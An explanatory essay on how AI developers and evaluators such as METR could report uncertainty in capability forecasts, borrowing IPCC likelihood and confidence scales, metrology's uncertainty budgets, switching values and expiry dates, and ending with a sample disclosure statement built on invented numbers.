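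| What varies | Speedup | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| The sample, with the method fixed | 1.5 to 2.8 | 9 to 16 months |
| The analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 | 8 to 22 months |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 17 months |
| METR's overall judgement | 1.3 to 3 | 8 to 18 months |

The figure for all developers, 1.4, falls outside the 95% interval, so someone who saw only the interval would have thought 1.4 very unlikely. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

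*Input uncertainty* is uncertainty about the numbers that go into a forecast, such as the growth rate or the position of the capability threshold. *Model doubt* is doubt about whether the formula and its unit describe the danger at all. In a statement that uncutnews.ch reprints in German, METR warns that real-world effects have sometimes grown faster than the index. An interval calculated from the index cannot account for that difference.

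Published intervals mostly cover measurement error because software can calculate it by refitting a trend to resampled data. Resampling can't account for models that nobody has built. More data narrows the interval without making the trend's formula more reliable, so an estimate can look most certain just before a new algorithm makes it useless.

### Conventions in climate science and metrology

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, separates the strength of the evidence from the probability of an outcome. Its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines a scale for each. *Confidence* runs from very low to very high and depends on how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. *Likelihood* expresses probability in fixed terms, so "likely" means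 at least 66% and "very unlikely" means at most 10%.

An earlier IPCC text uses dice and coins to illustrate the difference between likelihood and confidence. People can have high confidence that two rolls of a die are extremely unlikely to give two sixes, and equally high confidence that a coin has even odds of landing heads. An AI developer, by contrast, may think a tenfold advance is unlikely in the next six months but have low confidence in that judgment, because the estimated rate comes from only three past events.

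The IPCC's 2013 *Technical Summary* also adjusted its numbers for doubt about the models. It took the range of future warming that contained 90% of model results and called it only "likely", meaning at least a 66% chance, to allow for errors that the spread of the models didn't capture. If METR's 95% interval had only a 66% chance of containing the true value, the corresponding 95% interval would run from about 1.2 to 4.2. This correction is crude, but it makes the analyst quantify the doubt. The two scales need explaining wherever they appear, since IPCC author teams have combined them in different ways.

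Metrologists, who study measurement, are stricter about arithmetic. Laboratories follow the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, an international standard first published in 1993. They list every source of uncertainty they recognize, including those they can only judge, and express each as a standard deviation $u_i$. For a result $y=f(x_1,x_2,\dots)$ with independent inputs, the combined uncertainty $u$ is approximately

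$$u^2=\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2u_i^2$$

The invented estimate puts the threshold at 30 times today's effective compute, which leaves 16 months if growth is 12-fold a year. If the margin could be anywhere from 10× to 100×, it contributes about 3.2 months of uncertainty. If annual growth could be anywhere from 6× to 24×, it contributes 2.6 months. The combined uncertainty is about 4 months. Laboratories usually double this figure and say that they have done so, which here gives 16 ± 8 months. Listing the contributions lets readers see that none of them covers a sudden advance.

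Metrologists also recognize *definitional uncertainty*, which better tests can't remove because it comes from not fully specifying what is being measured. For example, a threshold of "significant help to a novice" doesn't specify the novice's training, the time allowed or the success rate that counts.

### The elements of a good report

A single date leaves out the early part of the distribution, where a new method matters most. The next table uses the ranges above, with all values equally likely on a logarithmic scale. The last column adds tenfold advances that arrive independently once every four years on average, a rate suggested by the historical count. Growth in this calculation excludes those advances, so they are not counted twice.

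| Time from now | Chance of crossing, no large advances | Chance with large advances |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0% | 7% |
| 12 months | 12% | 31% |
| 18 months | 62% | 74% |
| 24 months | 92% | 95% |

Large advances move the median date for reaching the threshold by only two or three months, but they raise the chance of reaching it within six months from zero to 7%. A developer deciding whether it can delay safeguards until autumn needs the six-month figure.

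The developer should also state the rate of algorithmic progress it assumed and which past advances that rate includes, so that outsiders can substitute their own rate and recalculate. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists forecasts of algorithmic efficiency among the kinds of evidence companies can gather when they assess risks.

British officials already have to report switching values for spending proposals, which show how far an input would have to change to reverse the conclusion. For the AI estimate, the switching value is the sudden algorithmic gain that would use up the safety margin within six months. It is about ninefold at the central inputs, but only twofold if the margin is 10× and growth is 24× a year. Both numbers belong in the report, because many post-training methods could supply a twofold gain.

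A conditional statement lets a developer separate what it knows fairly well from what it is guessing. "If no large advance arrives, no model will cross within six months" can deserve more confidence than any forecast of the advance. For this reason, Mastrandrea and colleagues advise climate scientists to consider rating the certainty of a cause and its effect separately. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt wrote that if the fourfold gain were real, his median forecast for an automated coder would move from four years away to about 1.3. He thought the real gain was closer to 1.55-fold, so readers could see both what he believed and what finding would change his forecast.

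An estimate also needs a date on which it lapses. One way to choose the date is to ask when steady growth will have reduced the switching value to the size of an ordinary improvement. If $M$ is the margin, $g$ the growth rate of the logarithm of effective compute and $k$ the gain from an ordinary improvement, the estimate should lapse after

$$h=\frac{\ln(M/k)}{g}$$

Davidson and colleagues found that most post-training enhancements were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute. With $k=5$, the estimate lapses in just under nine months if the margin is 30× and annual growth is 12-fold, and in less than three months if the margin is 10× and annual growth is 24-fold.

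Some events should force a review before that date, such as a new stage of training or a measured gain above a stated size. Similarly, the EU code requires a company to tell the EU's AI Office which foreseeable conditions would undermine its reasons for accepting a model's risks.

### What AI developers and evaluators report

When a model succeeds at nearly all the hardest tasks, testers can report only a minimum for its capability, as METR did for Mythos Preview. The 125-fold safety margin calculated from that 16-hour minimum was therefore a maximum. A safety case needs a minimum margin, and a margin of "at most 125-fold" could be as small as twofold.

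Failures can supply an upper bound on ability. If a model fails $n$ independent attempts at a dangerous task, the highest success rate $p$ still compatible with that result at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05$$

A model that fails twenty times in a row could still have a success rate of up to 14%. That bound applies only to the model, prompts and tools tested, so the developer has to report those too.

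In their risk reports, developers often state which side of a threshold a model is on but not how close it is. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2", the level that defines its threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording may have matched Anthropic's best guess, but it omitted that a slightly higher estimate would have changed the conclusion.

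The IPCC's separate scales for likelihood and confidence would have suited Anthropic's February report better, because METR accepted the report's conclusion but not its evidence. A statement such as "very unlikely, low confidence" would have given readers both parts of METR's judgment.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gives its assessment window, February 16 to March 16, at the top. Readers can therefore tell which models and practices METR assessed, but they still have to decide when the findings are out of date.

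The EU code goes further by requiring a forecast. Companies that sign its safety chapter define risk tiers, then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on forecasts made with other companies. They must also justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties. METR (2025) includes a section for these timelines in a sample safety framework that any company can copy.

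This rule makes a company put its expectations in writing, so regulators can compare them with what happens. But a company could answer "two to five years" and list "continued algorithmic progress" as an assumption. The rule doesn't require it to say how large an advance would make the estimate wrong. Much of the detail may stay with the AI Office, because the code lets companies publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce the risks.

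The first International AI Safety Report (2025), written with contributions from nearly 100 experts, described disagreement over whether capabilities would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly. That was an honest account of expert opinion, but without probabilities a government can't use it to calculate the chance of crossing a threshold before safeguards are ready. Asking each expert for a probability and publishing the spread would have preserved the disagreement and given governments numbers they could use.

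### When the evidence is secret

For its November assessment, METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic cut the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, according to thezvi. Outsiders also can't calculate a switching value without the breakdown of progress by compute, data and algorithms.

To limit the harm from withholding evidence, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table shows readers which conclusions depend on hidden material, but not what that material suggested. METR warns that much of the material had several plausible interpretations. In the version on uncutnews.ch, METR accepts that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

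Because readers can't check the evidence, METR's independence matters more. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the models. According to Mother Jones, METR disclosed that one co-author had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. METR has since changed its rules so that anyone who receives a similar offer must step aside.

A review without redactions can still rest on limited evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic removed nothing, although it had the right to veto the whole review. But they had worked only from the company's internal risk report. A redaction statement is most useful when the review also describes what the reviewers were allowed to see.

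In October, Anthropic agreed to better terms for six METR staff who work inside the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they can publish without prior approval. Anthropic can ask for removals only in limited categories, such as customer data and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may describe what kind of information was removed and whether it agrees with the removal. These terms did not apply to the November assessment, which began earlier. They may also not help much with a sudden advance, since Anthropic can still keep a new architecture secret.

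### Objections to fuller reporting

McCandlish defended Anthropic's November redactions partly on safety grounds. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, he argues that revealing what drives the speedup could show other developers how to achieve it and so increase the risks that worry METR. The objection is serious because post-training methods spread easily.

But readers mostly need to know how large an advance is, rather than how it works. A developer could disclose that its newest method gave a threefold to tenfold gain and withhold everything else, much as Google did with its quantum algorithm, or give the exact figure only to a regulator. Disclosing even the size tells rivals that there is something worth looking for, so this only reduces the problem. OpenAI has shown that more disclosure is possible. In November, according to Mother Jones, it published richer data than METR could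 and found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a similar measure.

Wide ranges can paralyse decisions, as another objection holds, but only for some ratios of loss to cost. Suppose safeguards cost $C$ and would prevent a loss $L$ if a model crossed the threshold within six months. Installing them is worthwhile on average if the chance of crossing is above $C/L$. In the example above, that chance is 7%, or anywhere from 1% to 19% given the wide uncertainty in a rate of large advances estimated from three events in 12 years. If the loss is more than 100 times the cost, the safeguards are worth installing anywhere in the range. If it is less than five times the cost, they aren't. The uncertainty affects the decision only between those ratios, where reporting a flat 7% would hide a real difficulty.

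A wide range can also let people justify any policy by picking the end they like. Single dates don't prevent this, since a politician can already choose between a forecaster who says 2027 and one who says 2047. A better protection is to fix the rule before the estimate arrives, such as a commitment to install safeguards once the chance of crossing the threshold within six months exceeds 5%. People can then argue about whether 5% is an acceptable risk, but a developer can't avoid acting by pointing to the optimistic end of a forecast.

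### A model statement

A developer might write: "Our latest model remains well below our threshold for biological weapons." With the invented numbers used above, a fuller version could read:

> On March 1, 2027, we estimated that a model would need about 30 times the effective compute of our latest one to reach our threshold for biological weapons, though the true figure could be anywhere from 10 to 100 times. We assume that effective compute grows 6- to 24-fold a year, with an additional tenfold advance about once every four years. We put the chance of crossing the threshold by September 1 at 7%, or between 1% and 19% if we are wrong about how often large advances arrive. We expect no crossing by then without a large advance. An advance of about ninefold would be enough to cross it, as would a twofold one at the pessimistic end of our ranges. We have low confidence that effective compute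 tracks this danger, because we have checked the link only on models trained with our current method, and our percentages don't account for that doubt. This estimate expires on September 1, 2027. We will review it sooner if we add a new stage of training, if any method gives a twofold gain, or if novices using the model complete a laboratory task that they previously failed. We have withheld the details of one training method but included its gain in the growth rate.
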